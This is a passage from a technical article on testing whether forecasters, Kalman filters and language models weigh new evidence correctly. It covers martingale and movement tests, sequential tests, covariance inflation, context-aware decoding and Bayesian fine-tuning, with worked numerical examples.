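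movement = (p′ − p)²

uncertainty reduction = p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)

When a Bayesian's probability changes from p to p′, the movement, (p′ − p)², must on average equal the reduction in uncertainty, p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′), whatever the evidence. Movement minus uncertainty reduction simplifies to (2p − 1)(p − p′), which averages zero when p′ averages p. If movement is too high, beliefs tend to return towards 0.5, as they do after overreaction. If it is too low, they tend to keep moving away from 0.5, as they do when a system underweights evidence and has to catch up later.

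Dividing average movement by average uncertainty reduction gives a ratio that should be 1. Augenblick and Rabin calculated it for 3,408 volunteers forecasting world events and got 1.20, or 20% too much movement. The ratio was 1.046 for a betting exchange's odds on sports matches, and 1.012 after they removed very small trades.

Augenblick and Rabin also tested the algorithm that the baseball website FanGraphs uses to estimate each team's chance of winning after every play, based on similar situations in past games. Over 11,753 games, its ratio was 0.931. The difference from 1 is small but far too large to be chance, and they found it without knowing how the algorithm worked or what the right probabilities were. One possible reason is that the game had changed, so averages from the past ten years understated how often a leading team now wins. They also point out that the algorithm can be well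 calibrated and still fail the test, because calibration compares each forecast only with the final result.

The test needs a fair amount of data. In simulations of a system that gave each signal 85% of its proper weight, the test detected the fault 63% of the time with 100 series of beliefs, but only 13% of the time with ten. An autocorrelation test, which checks whether successive changes in belief are related, detected it 14% of the time with 100 series. Simpler versions of the autocorrelation test also raised false alarms in 67% to 100% of simulations with perfectly Bayesian beliefs. These versions assume that changes have a constant typical size, but beliefs near 0 or 1 change much less than beliefs near 0.5. Operators therefore can't apply the filter's whiteness test to probabilities without adjusting it.

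### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, designed a similar test for language models. They fit a straight line that predicts the change in a belief from the belief itself:

change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant

The slope M is the Martingale Score, which should be zero. If it is positive, high beliefs tend to rise and low beliefs tend to fall, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. With a score of 0.1, a belief that starts at 0.8 changes on average by 0.05 more than one that starts at 0.3.

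The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on three kinds of question. Some asked for forecasts of events after the models' training data ended, some came from a Reddit forum where people invite challenges to their opinions, and some asked whether a conference should accept a scientific paper, given its abstract and reviews. The models either reasoned step by step or debated with a copy of themselves. GPT-4o judged each step, scoring the belief expressed in it from 0 to 1. Its scores correlated with those of other judges, including two people, at between 0.72 and 0.88.

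With step-by-step reasoning, the Martingale Score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, question type and instructions. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. Each score is for a single step, so the effect can build up over a long chain of reasoning. With debate, none of the forecast scores differed reliably from zero, but the effect remained for papers. Instructions made little difference overall. The average was 0.072 when the prompt encouraged critical thinking, 0.075 with no special instructions and 0.082 when the prompt told the model to favour its first opinion.

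Forecasts were less accurate where the score was further from zero. Step-by-step forecasts were slightly better than always answering 50% when the score was near zero, and worse when it was 0.04. He et al. could not show the same link for paper reviews, possibly because acceptance decisions are unreliable.

The experiments mostly measured how a model's beliefs changed while it reasoned, not how it responded to new outside facts. A positive score therefore shows that a model's reasoning tends to reinforce its initial belief, but the model may or may not underweight a new document. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) comes closer to measuring the response to new facts by applying both the slope and the movement test to language-model agents that gather evidence over several cycles.

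### What tests on forecasts alone miss

Neither test can detect the fault in the example with one 80% signal. When the belief moves from 0.5 to 0.65 or 0.35, movement is 0.15² = 0.0225, and uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.25 to 0.2275. Movement equals the fall in uncertainty for any change that starts at 0.5. The Martingale Score has no slope to measure because every case starts from the same belief, and the rises and falls average zero.

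A second signal of the same reliability reveals the fault. Suppose the system again moves half as far as Bayes' rule requires from its current belief. Its belief goes from 0.65 to 0.766 after a favourable signal and to 0.484 after an unfavourable one. The second signal will be favourable 68% of the time because the true probability is 0.8, so the new belief averages about 0.675. The system's belief rises by 0.025 on average when it starts at 0.65, and falls by the same amount when it starts at 0.35. The Martingale Score is 0.025/0.15, or about 0.17. Average movement is 0.018 and average uncertainty reduction is 0.026, a ratio of 0.70.

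Measurement noise can hide underweighting. If chance makes a recorded belief too high, the next one will probably be lower, which looks like overreaction. Augenblick and Rabin show that noise with variance σ² adds 2σ² to the difference between movement and uncertainty reduction. In the example, noise with a standard deviation of about 0.06 would make both tests give the result expected of a Bayesian.

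Both tests can also indicate faulty updating when only the starting beliefs are wrong. For example, a system might give a probability of 0.6 to events that happen 80% of the time, and 0.4 to events that happen 20% of the time, but apply Bayes' rule perfectly. After a signal that is correct 80% of the time, its belief of 0.6 rises to 0.67 on average, because the evidence tends to favour the outcome it had underrated. Its Martingale Score is 0.7, far higher than that of the system that underweights evidence. If the starting beliefs are too extreme, the score is negative and correct updates look like overreaction.

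This makes He and colleagues' results harder to interpret. If a model states its early beliefs too cautiously, or a judge scores tentative wording too close to 0.5, the Martingale Score would rise even without entrenchment. Badly calibrated early beliefs could also explain part of the score's link with accuracy.

A system that ignores some evidence completely may pass both tests because, as Augenblick and Rabin explain, its beliefs look like those of a Bayesian who never received that evidence. For example, a forecaster who never looks at the barometer passes them, as well as the calibration check described earlier. Opposite faults can also cancel out. In the betting data, prices moved too much early in matches and too little later, and these errors nearly balanced over whole matches.

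### Inserting evidence with a known effect

Operators can avoid these ambiguities by giving the system evidence whose correct effect they know. The belief-weight experiments with coin tosses used this method in a laboratory, and operators can also use it as a routine check.

The test cases should resemble the system's normal work but have an answer that can be calculated. The autoregressive series in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* do, and the researchers kept the test series separate from the training series so the model could not succeed by remembering the answers. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), which tests whether language models can stand in for people in business experiments, uses simulated demand for a product. Demand combines a temporary shock, which affects only one period, with a permanent one. The model plays 67 managers who each make forecasts over 50 rounds.

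The random-walk formula gives the correct gain in that test. With permanent shocks of standard deviation 40 and temporary ones of 10, r/q is 100/1,600, and the gain should be about 0.94. With no permanent shocks, the gain should fall towards zero as observations accumulate. Earlier research had found that people underreact in unstable conditions like the first and overreact in stable ones like the second. A check that used only one condition could therefore make the same forecaster seem prone to underreaction or to overreaction, depending on the condition.

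For a system that reports probabilities, a routine check could go as follows.

1. Ask for a probability in a fresh copy of the system, so that the test can't affect its live memory or users.
2. Add evidence of known reliability and ask again, repeating both questions to average out random variation.
3. Calculate the correct change from the system's own starting belief, so that a badly calibrated prior doesn't count as a wrong update.
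4. Plot the actual changes in log odds against the correct ones. A slope below 1 indicates underweighting.

In the example with one 80% signal, the log odds should change by 1.39. A move to 0.65 changes them by only 0.62, so the slope is 0.45. If answers to the same prompt vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of 25 answers has a standard error of 0.02, small enough to distinguish 0.65 from 0.8.

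The cases should include strong and weak evidence both for and against the system's belief. Some should contain irrelevant text or a second copy of the same report, neither of which should change the answer. Without these cases, a system that reacts strongly to everything could appear to have stopped underweighting evidence. If the system reads retrieved documents, each case also needs enough information about the source to calculate how much to trust it.

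For a state estimator, engineers can add an artificial jump to recorded measurements, like the one in the random-walk example, replay them through a copy of the filter, and measure how much of the error remains after a set number of readings. The same replay shows whether the gate accepts or rejects the new readings.

Operators should repeat the check after any change to the model, its prompt or the way it summarises earlier evidence, because in the coin experiments wording and layout alone could change how much weight the system gave to evidence. Changing the numbers in each case while keeping its structure prevents the system from learning the test. Operators still need the tests on real forecasts, because a good result on cases with a calculable answer may not carry over to ordinary use.

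### Late outcomes and repeated testing

Outcomes often arrive late, and the first to arrive can be misleading. Suppose 10% of a lender's borrowers default within a year, spread evenly over the year. After three months, the lender knows the final outcome of only 2.5% of the loans, all of them defaults. A correct forecast of 10% would look far too low compared with those outcomes. The lender should wait to evaluate the forecast until all the loans made in a given month are a year old, or use forecasts of default within three months instead.

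Until the outcome is known, a later forecast of the same event can stand in for it. If a system has underweighted the latest evidence, its next revision will tend to go in the same direction as the last. In the two-signal example, the second revision averages 0.17 times the first, whereas the slope with actual outcomes is 1. The relationship is weaker with the later forecast because that forecast also underweights evidence.

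Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, run on new data every day, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm within 20 days. Repeating the test on all the data collected so far raises the chance more slowly, but given enough time a false alarm becomes almost certain.

Sequential tests allow an operator to look after every observation. One kind keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each reading, the operator multiplies the score by the probability density of the prediction error under a specified fault, divided by its density under the filter's own assumptions. If the fault is that errors have four times their predicted variance, the multiplier is

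0.5 × exp(0.375 × NIS)

A reading with an NIS of 1 multiplies the score by 0.73, and one with an NIS of 6 multiplies it by 4.7. In a correct filter, each multiplier averages exactly 1 regardless of earlier readings, so by Ville's inequality the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, and at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching 1,000. The overconfident filter's score, growing at its average rate, would reach 1,000 after about five readings.

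A long healthy period makes the score very small, so a later fault takes longer to detect. After 1,000 readings from a correct filter, the score would typically take about 200 readings to return to 1 under a new fault of the same size. Operators can avoid this delay by resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. They lose the permanent guarantee, but the average wait for a false alarm is still at least as many readings as the threshold. At ten readings a second, a threshold of 1,000 guarantees an average wait of only 100 seconds. Raising the threshold to a billion guarantees an average of more than three years, and the overconfident filter is still detected after about 14 readings.

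The same method works for probability forecasts even when the outcomes are unknown. The multiplier can be 1 + d, where d is the change in a belief, positive if the belief moves further in the direction it already leaned and negative if it moves back. The multiplier averages 1 for a Bayesian with accurate starting beliefs. In the two-signal example, the score would take about 185 cases to reach 20, so this test suits systems that make many forecasts. If one piece of news changes several forecasts, the operator should average their multipliers and count them as a single step, because the guarantee fails if related changes are counted separately. Badly calibrated starting beliefs could also cause an alarm, and the operator can check for this by inserting evidence with a known effect.

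## Correcting the weighting

A system can underweight evidence because its assumed variances are wrong, because it treats a nonlinear measurement as linear, or because it never learned to combine observations. These faults can produce similar test results, but they need different remedies. Most remedies also make a system overreact if they are applied too strongly or if the system didn't have the fault.

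### Process noise, inflation and forgetting

The most direct way to correct an overconfident Kalman filter is to raise its assumed process noise, q. In the random-walk example, changing q from 0.01 to its true value of 1 raises the gain from 0.095 to 0.618. Engineers often don't know the true value, so they may use another method to keep the forecast variance from becoming too small.

Covariance inflation multiplies the forecast variance by a constant c, usually slightly above 1, at every step. For the random walk, the gain then settles where

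K/(1 − K) = c × (K + q/r)

The table shows how inflation affects a filter that assumes q = 0.01 and r = 1. The filter can't distinguish the cases in the last two columns in advance, because they differ only in how fast the quantity actually moves.

| Inflation factor | Gain | Actual error variance if true q is 1 | Actual error variance if true q is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 0.095 | 4.57 | 0.095 |
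| 1.05 | 0.12 | 3.48 | 0.098 |
| 1.5 | 0.35 | 0.94 | 0.22 |
| 2.58 | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

A factor of 1.5 removes most of the excess error if the filter was overconfident, but it more than doubles the error variance if the settings were already right, because the filter starts to follow the sensor's noise. At a factor of 10, its estimate nearly matches each reading. A factor of 1.05 is fairly safe but hardly corrects a fault this large.

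Inflation also can't correct a variance of zero, which represents complete certainty, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero. Adding process noise makes the variance positive again, so it is the better choice in that case.

A forgetting factor reduces the weight of old evidence instead. Before adding each new observation, the system multiplies the weight of every earlier one by a number just below 1. With a factor of 0.98, the latest observation has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.98, and one from 50 steps earlier 0.36. The weights add up to 1/(1 − 0.98) = 50, so the estimate is based on the equivalent of about 50 full-weight observations, and the gain settles at 1/50, or 0.02. A filter that assumes q = 0 and multiplies its variance by 1/0.98 at each step settles at the same gain.

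The right memory length depends on how fast the quantity changes. For a constant quantity, a factor of 0.98 stops the error variance from falling below about 1% of the sensor's, while a plain average would keep improving. For the random walk with q = 1, a memory of 50 observations is far too long and gives an error variance of about 24. The correct gain of 0.618 corresponds to a memory of only 1.6 observations.

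Forgetting can also cause overreaction after a gap in the data. If the readings stop for 100 steps but the system keeps discounting its old evidence, the variance grows about 7.5 times. The first reading after the gap gets a gain of 0.13 instead of 0.02, even if nothing has changed.

### Letting the errors set the correction

A fixed factor applies whether or not the filter is currently overconfident. Some filters instead adjust themselves when their prediction errors are larger than expected, as measured by the normalised innovation squared (NIS).

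*Uncertainty-Guided Live Measurement Sequencing for Fast SAR ADC Linearity Testing* (Schey, Karoonlatifi and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple version of this correction, used to test chips that convert voltages into numbers. A filter estimates small manufacturing errors in each chip. If the NIS of a measurement exceeds a threshold, the filter multiplies its whole covariance matrix by a constant, which gives the next few measurements more influence. With a threshold of 4, a correct filter would trigger this rule by chance on about 5% of its readings. A higher threshold would reduce this needless inflation but slow the correction of an overconfident filter.

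The estimates improved quickly, then became slightly worse late in the test. Schey and colleagues attribute the late decline to overconfidence, because they had set the process noise to zero. When they based each measurement on only 8 samples, the estimates improved faster at first but were more erratic, and one error measure rose temporarily. They explain that the noisier measurements caused stronger updates, some of them in the wrong direction. They didn't run the filter without the inflation rule, so the results don't show how much the rule helped.

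*CAR-EnKF* (Jiang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more targeted correction for ensemble Kalman filters. It addresses overconfidence caused by nonlinear measurements, which affected the spacecraft's lidar. The filter first updates its estimate, then recalculates how the measurement responds to changes around the new estimate and uses this to work out the remaining variance. If the total variance would be larger than before the measurement, the filter discards the update.

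The second part of the method widens the predicted variance of the prediction error. To decide how much, the filter compares the measurement predicted from the average of its simulations with the average of the measurements they predict individually. Suppose a sensor measures x², and two simulations put x at 1 and 3. Their average is 2, whose square is 4, but the average of the two squares is 5. The difference, d, is −1. For a linear measurement d would be 0. The filter adds βd² to the predicted variance and adjusts β after each step:

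smoothed NIS = 0.9 × previous smoothed NIS + 0.1 × latest NIS

new β = β + 0.1 × (smoothed NIS − m), or 0 if this is negative

Here m is the number of measurements per step, and the NIS should average m. With 20 measurements per step and a smoothed NIS of 30, β rises by 1. Smoothing prevents a single bad reading from changing β much.

Raising β corrects the underweighting of later measurements, although it lowers the gain for the current one. In the example with two simulations, if the sensor's noise variance is 1, a β of 2 reduces the gain from 0.242 to 0.229. But the variance after the update rises from 0.06 to 0.17 under the standard formula, so later measurements count for much more. NASA's underweighting on the Shuttle worked in the same way.

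The researchers compared the method with ordinary ensemble filters that used a fixed inflation factor of 1.05. In the first test, a simulated robot mapped 150 landmarks while working out its own position. Recalculating the variance cut the errors in the map and the robot's position by about 20%, and adding the adjustable β brought the reduction to about 50%. The second test used Lorenz-96, a simplified model of the atmosphere with 40 variables, and the sensors measured the squares of half of them. The complete method reduced the error by 99.5% in one type of ensemble filter and 99.9% in another. With less accurate sensors, the advantage shrank to about 10% in both tests.

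Changing the fixed inflation factor to 1 or 1.1 made almost no difference to the ordinary filter, so slightly better tuning would not have fixed it. Jiang, Tao and colleagues didn't report results for larger factors. The filters in the Lorenz-96 test had a perfect model of the dynamics, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the model is wrong.

The method can't correct every high NIS. If the measurement is linear, d is zero and β has no effect, so the overconfident random-walk filter would keep its gain of 0.095. The researchers argue that inflation is weakly justified for linear measurements, because an ensemble that starts with the right spread will have the right forecast variance on average. But their argument covers only forecasting. Small ensembles still become overconfident once they start using measurements, as in the earlier example with nine simulations, so modest inflation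 can help with linear measurements too.

### What recalibrating the output can't do

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommended for overconfident classifiers, adjusts a classifier's output probabilities without changing the classifier itself. It divides all the log-odds by a constant T, which engineers choose so that the probabilities fit a set of known outcomes.

Suppose a model's log-odds for a claim are 4.6, a probability of 99%. It then receives evidence worth −4.6, which should bring the log-odds to 0, or 50%. If the model counts only half of that evidence, the log-odds end at 2.3, or 91%. Temperature scaling with T = 2 reduces this to 1.15, or 76%. But it also reduces the original belief from 99% to 91%, although nothing was wrong with that belief.

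After temperature scaling, the evidence still cancels only half of the belief, because scaling shrinks both by the same factor. In the test with inserted evidence, the slope would worsen from 0.5 to 0.25, because the evidence should change the log-odds by 4.6 and the model's change would fall from 2.3 to 1.15. A higher temperature would bring the answer closer to 50% but never to it, and would weaken every other belief as well. Temperature scaling suits a model whose probabilities are all too extreme by a similar factor, such as a classifier that has memorised its training examples.

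Adaptive conformal methods have a similar limit. They put an interval around each forecast and adjust its width as outcomes arrive. For 95% coverage, a simple version widens the interval by 0.95 of a step after a miss and narrows it by 0.05 of a step after a hit. The width stays steady only if there are 19 hits for every miss, so over time 95% of outcomes fall inside. This works even when the forecasts are poor, as long as the errors are bounded.

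For the overconfident random-walk filter, the method would widen the interval from 2.1 units either side of the forecast to about 5.0. A filter with the correct gain would need only about 3.2, so the faulty update makes the interval wider than necessary. The central forecast wouldn't change, so after a sudden jump of 10, the filter would still be off by 3.7 units ten readings later. The misses would also still come in runs, since one large error tends to follow another.

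Some versions adjust the upper and lower limits separately, so the interval can shift towards recent outcomes. But it shifts only after misses have occurred, and the filter's own estimate stays the same. These methods are useful when an operator can't change the forecasting system and mainly needs to know how far off its forecasts might be.

### Context-aware decoding

For a language model, a developer can increase the effect of the evidence without weakening the original belief. Context-aware decoding runs the model twice, once with a document in the prompt and once without, and combines the results:

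corrected log-odds = (1 + α) × log-odds with the document − α × log-odds without it

In the example, the log-odds are 2.3 with the evidence and 4.6 without it. With α = 1, the corrected value is 2 × 2.3 − 4.6 = 0, the correct answer. The formula keeps the original belief and multiplies the document's effect by 1 + α. If a model counts only a fraction g of the evidence, the right value of α is therefore 1/g − 1, which is also the expression for the slope in the error-revision regression.

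The correction increases the weight of false documents as well as true ones. Suppose a model gives a true claim log-odds of 4.6, and a false document lowers them to −1, a probability of 27%. With α = 1, the corrected log-odds are 2 × (−1) − 4.6 = −6.6, a probability of about 0.1%. The model was already giving the document too much weight, and the correction makes it almost certain that the true claim is false. *CoCoA* (2025) adds that a fixed α corrects too much when the document agrees with the model and too little when the conflict is subtle.

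In *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this on four open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They first asked each model every question in three wordings without a document, and kept only the questions it answered consistently right or consistently wrong. They then supplied a true or false document. The table shows the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one, averaged over the four models.

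| Situation | Ordinary decoding | Context-aware, α = 1 | Adaptive method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory wrong, document right | 81.7% | 46.0% | 83.3% |
| Memory right, document wrong | 3.1% | 0.4% | 22.1% |
| Both right | 81.8% | 38.8% | 85.2% |

Context-aware decoding did worse than ordinary decoding even when the document was right. These models already followed most documents with ordinary decoding, so they had little underweighting to correct. The method also applies its formula to every token, including the one that ends the answer. One Llama model continued past the correct name and copied whole sentences, while a Qwen model stopped early and shortened "Alexander Fleming" to "Alexander". Exact matching counts both as errors, but a score that gives credit for partial matches also fell sharply.

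Reducing the document's influence doesn't solve the problem on its own. The researchers also tried fixed settings that mix the two sets of log-odds without amplifying the document, but none did well both when only the model's memory was right and when only the document was right. With no weight on the document, Llama 3 8B gave the right answer 92% of the time in the first case but only 2% of the time in the second. With three-quarters of the weight on the document, the figures were 18% and 71%.

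The adaptive method chooses a weight for each token. If the model's most likely token has a higher probability with the document than without it, the method amplifies the document's effect. Otherwise, it moves back towards the model's memory. The more the two sets of probabilities differ, the larger the adjustment. This worked much better than a fixed α, but the models still failed on more than three-quarters of the questions with a false document. A fluent false document can make a model very confident in a wrong answer.

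The adaptive method can also lower scores when the document is right. On one standard set of questions, it reduced Qwen's score from 60% to 48%, although its average over all the tests stayed close to that of ordinary decoding. Both methods need the model's probabilities for each token, so developers can't use them with services that return only text. The tested models are also old and small, and nobody has shown that newer reasoning models respond the same way.

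### Training on an ideal observer's answers

Training can teach a model to weigh evidence itself if developers can calculate the right response for enough examples. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which a model recommends flights to a simulated user with hidden preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user wanted.

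A program that followed Bayes' rule kept a probability for each of 624 possible sets of preferences. Its accuracy on new flights rose from 58% after the first round to 81% after the fifth. Most of the language models hardly improved after the first round. Asking them to reason step by step, presenting the flights as plain numbers and extending the task to 30 rounds made no meaningful difference.

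The researchers then fine-tuned each of three models in two ways, once on the flights that users wanted and once on the Bayesian program's recommendations, which were often wrong in the early rounds. The table shows the accuracy after five rounds of one of the models, Gemma 2 9B, which they trained only on flights.

| Task | Original model | Trained on true choices | Trained on the Bayesian program |
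|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Web shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% |

The Bayesian program's guesses make better training examples than the correct answers. Early on, the correct answer often depends on preferences the user hasn't yet revealed, so no forecaster could work it out from the evidence. The program's guess depends only on evidence the model also has, so training on it teaches the connection between that evidence and a sensible response.

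The training partly transferred to other tasks, but models trained directly on web shopping did better at it than models trained on flights. Training Qwen 2.5 7B on Bayesian examples rather than true choices gave only a 3-point advantage in shopping, compared with 15 points for flights. Qiu and colleagues also tested the models with 500 people. The trained models improved from round to round. The original models started well, probably because most people have predictable preferences such as cheaper flights, but didn't improve. People's choices sometimes contradicted their stated preferences, and the trained models handled this better than the Bayesian program, which assumed perfect consistency.

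In a follow-up, *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined what the training had changed. On held-out flight tasks, the Gemma model trained on the Bayesian program made the same choice as the program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the one trained on true choices. The original model did little better than chance. Reordering the evidence made no significant difference to either trained model, which is consistent with Bayes' rule, where the order of evidence should not matter.

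The researchers also read each model's inferences about the user from its internal activity and used them to calculate the best flight. This raised agreement only from 84% to 86% for the model trained on the Bayesian program, so that model was already using most of what it had inferred. Agreement rose more for the model trained on true choices, from 69% to 78%, so that model wasn't fully using useful information it had inferred.

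The better model was still too sure of its recommendations. It gave its chosen flight an average probability of 74%, while the Bayesian program gave its own choice 46%. The training examples contained the program's choices but not its probabilities, which may explain the difference. Temperature scaling could help, because the model mostly ranked the flights correctly and only its confidence was too high. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and left open whether the method would help larger models or models trained to reason.

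### Fine-tuning against overreaction

The same approach can correct the opposite fault. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* trained Qwen3-32B on about 30,000 examples from the autoregressive series described earlier. Each example gave the best possible forecast from the past values rather than the actual next value. The training cost a few hundred dollars because it changed only a small set of added parameters.

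Training moved the slope of forecast errors on revisions from between −0.456 and −0.260 to between −0.073 and −0.003, and none of the new slopes differed reliably from zero. Telling the model to act as a sophisticated, rational investor had almost no effect. A prompt that explained the bias and warned against it shrank the slopes to between −0.438 and −0.150.

The slope captures only some of the problems with the model's forecasts. When past values have no influence on future ones, every forecast in this experiment should be zero. After training, the model's forecasts for the next period had a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 4, down from 19. But its forecasts for two periods ahead had a mean of 6.0 and a standard deviation of 12. This hardly affected the regression, because the error of a good final forecast is unpredictable whatever the earlier forecast was.

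In a second experiment, the researchers trained the model to forecast monthly returns for large American companies. The original model extrapolated recent trends, so a return 10 percentage points higher in the latest month raised its forecast by 3.9 points. In the actual data, such a return was followed by a fall of about 0.5 points. After training, the model predicted a fall of 1.2 points. The training removed the original bias but may have overcorrected, although the estimate for actual returns is imprecise.

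The researchers had to train the stock model to predict realised returns because nobody knows the best possible forecast for a stock. They trained on returns from 2001 to 2011 and tested on 2016 to 2024, so a pattern that was stronger in the earlier period could explain the excess. They also trained separately for each task, so we don't know whether a model trained on artificial series would forecast stocks any better.

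### Better beliefs and better decisions

A model can estimate a probability correctly and still recommend the wrong action, or the reverse. Suppose a doctor should treat a disease whenever its probability exceeds 20%, and the true probability is 30%. A model could correctly estimate 30% but advise against treatment, or it could recommend treatment despite wrongly estimating 10%.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measured the two faults separately. They gave models a table of past cases, asked for the probability in a new case, and separately asked for a decision under stated costs. GPT-5.5 with moderate reasoning made no costly mistakes on the simplest problems. Without reasoning, it made many, mainly because its decisions didn't match its stated probabilities. Even when the prompt included the correct probability,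 it chose the best action only 87% to 90% of the time.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward accurate probabilities, good decisions, or both. Rewarding accurate probabilities improved the probabilities but didn't necessarily improve the decisions. Rewarding good decisions improved the decisions without improving the probabilities to match, perhaps because the model learned a shortcut. Rewarding both could improve both, even under costs that weren't used in training, but the gains depended on keeping the question format used in training. Developers should therefore test the output that users will rely on, in the format users will request it.

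### Counts, code and recent data

Some language models can already do the calculation without new training if they write out the counts, as Li and colleagues found with coin tosses. A developer can get the same benefit by keeping a running count in the system's stored notes instead of a summary that gives only the current conclusion. This takes little extra work when the evidence comes in equal units, but it doesn't help much with a claim from a source of uncertain reliability.

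A model can estimate how many times more likely each report would be if the claim were true than if it were false, and a program can multiply these ratios to carry out the update. This removes the arithmetic errors that Filbry and colleagues found and leaves a record that people can check. In Qiu and colleagues' task, asking a model for its beliefs about the user and calculating the recommendation in a program generally did better than asking for the recommendation directly. But someone has to specify the problem's structure in advance, which is feasible for flights and much harder for an open-ended conversation.

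Retraining on recent data updates a model's outdated starting beliefs, but it doesn't correct how the model weights new evidence. A model retrained on news from 2026 will know who won that year's elections, but it may underweight a document about the 2028 elections just as much as before.

A small amount of new data may also have little effect. Suppose 900 undated training documents name a company's former chief executive and 100 name the current one. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities match these proportions, so the model would give the current chief executive a probability of 10%. Raising this to 90% would require each new document to count 81 times as much as an old one. Adding dates to the documents is usually better, because the model can then learn that both names were correct at different times.

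Discarding old data makes estimates less precise. If a lender uses only the last three months of a three-year record, its estimate of a stable default rate will have 12 times the variance. The shorter record is better only if the rate has changed enough to make the older data misleading. Retraining on new data can also erase a model's other abilities, and the penalties used to protect them slow the new learning.

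### An order of repair

Because a later remedy can hide an earlier fault, the order matters.

1. Confirm that the evidence reaches the system. If a filter's gate rejects the readings, or a chatbot never runs its search, changing the weights will do nothing.
2. Correct the model itself, for example by adding a missing force to a filter or updating a language model's knowledge. Inflation can make a filter follow its sensor more closely, but it can't supply the missing force.
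3. Set the weights. For a filter, this means the process noise, a correction for curved measurements and, if necessary, mild inflation. For a language model, it means writing out counts or computing the update in code. If the fault arose in training, the developer may need to change the loss.
4. Fine-tune the model if the weights are still wrong and the developer can calculate what the right answers would be. Context-aware decoding is an alternative when the documents are reliable and tests show that the model underweights them.
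5. Recalibrate the stated probabilities or intervals last. Every earlier change alters the outputs, so a temperature that the developer chose beforehand would no longer fit.

After each step, the operator should repeat the check with inserted evidence. The operator should also check accuracy, since a larger response to the evidence isn't always better.

Repeating the check also shows when two remedies are correcting the same fault. Suppose a developer sets α = 1 for a model that counts half of its evidence, then switches on reasoning, and the model starts counting all of it. The belief of 4.6 would fall to −4.6 (1%) instead of 0 (50%). The check would give a slope of 2, and the developer could correct this by setting α back to 0.
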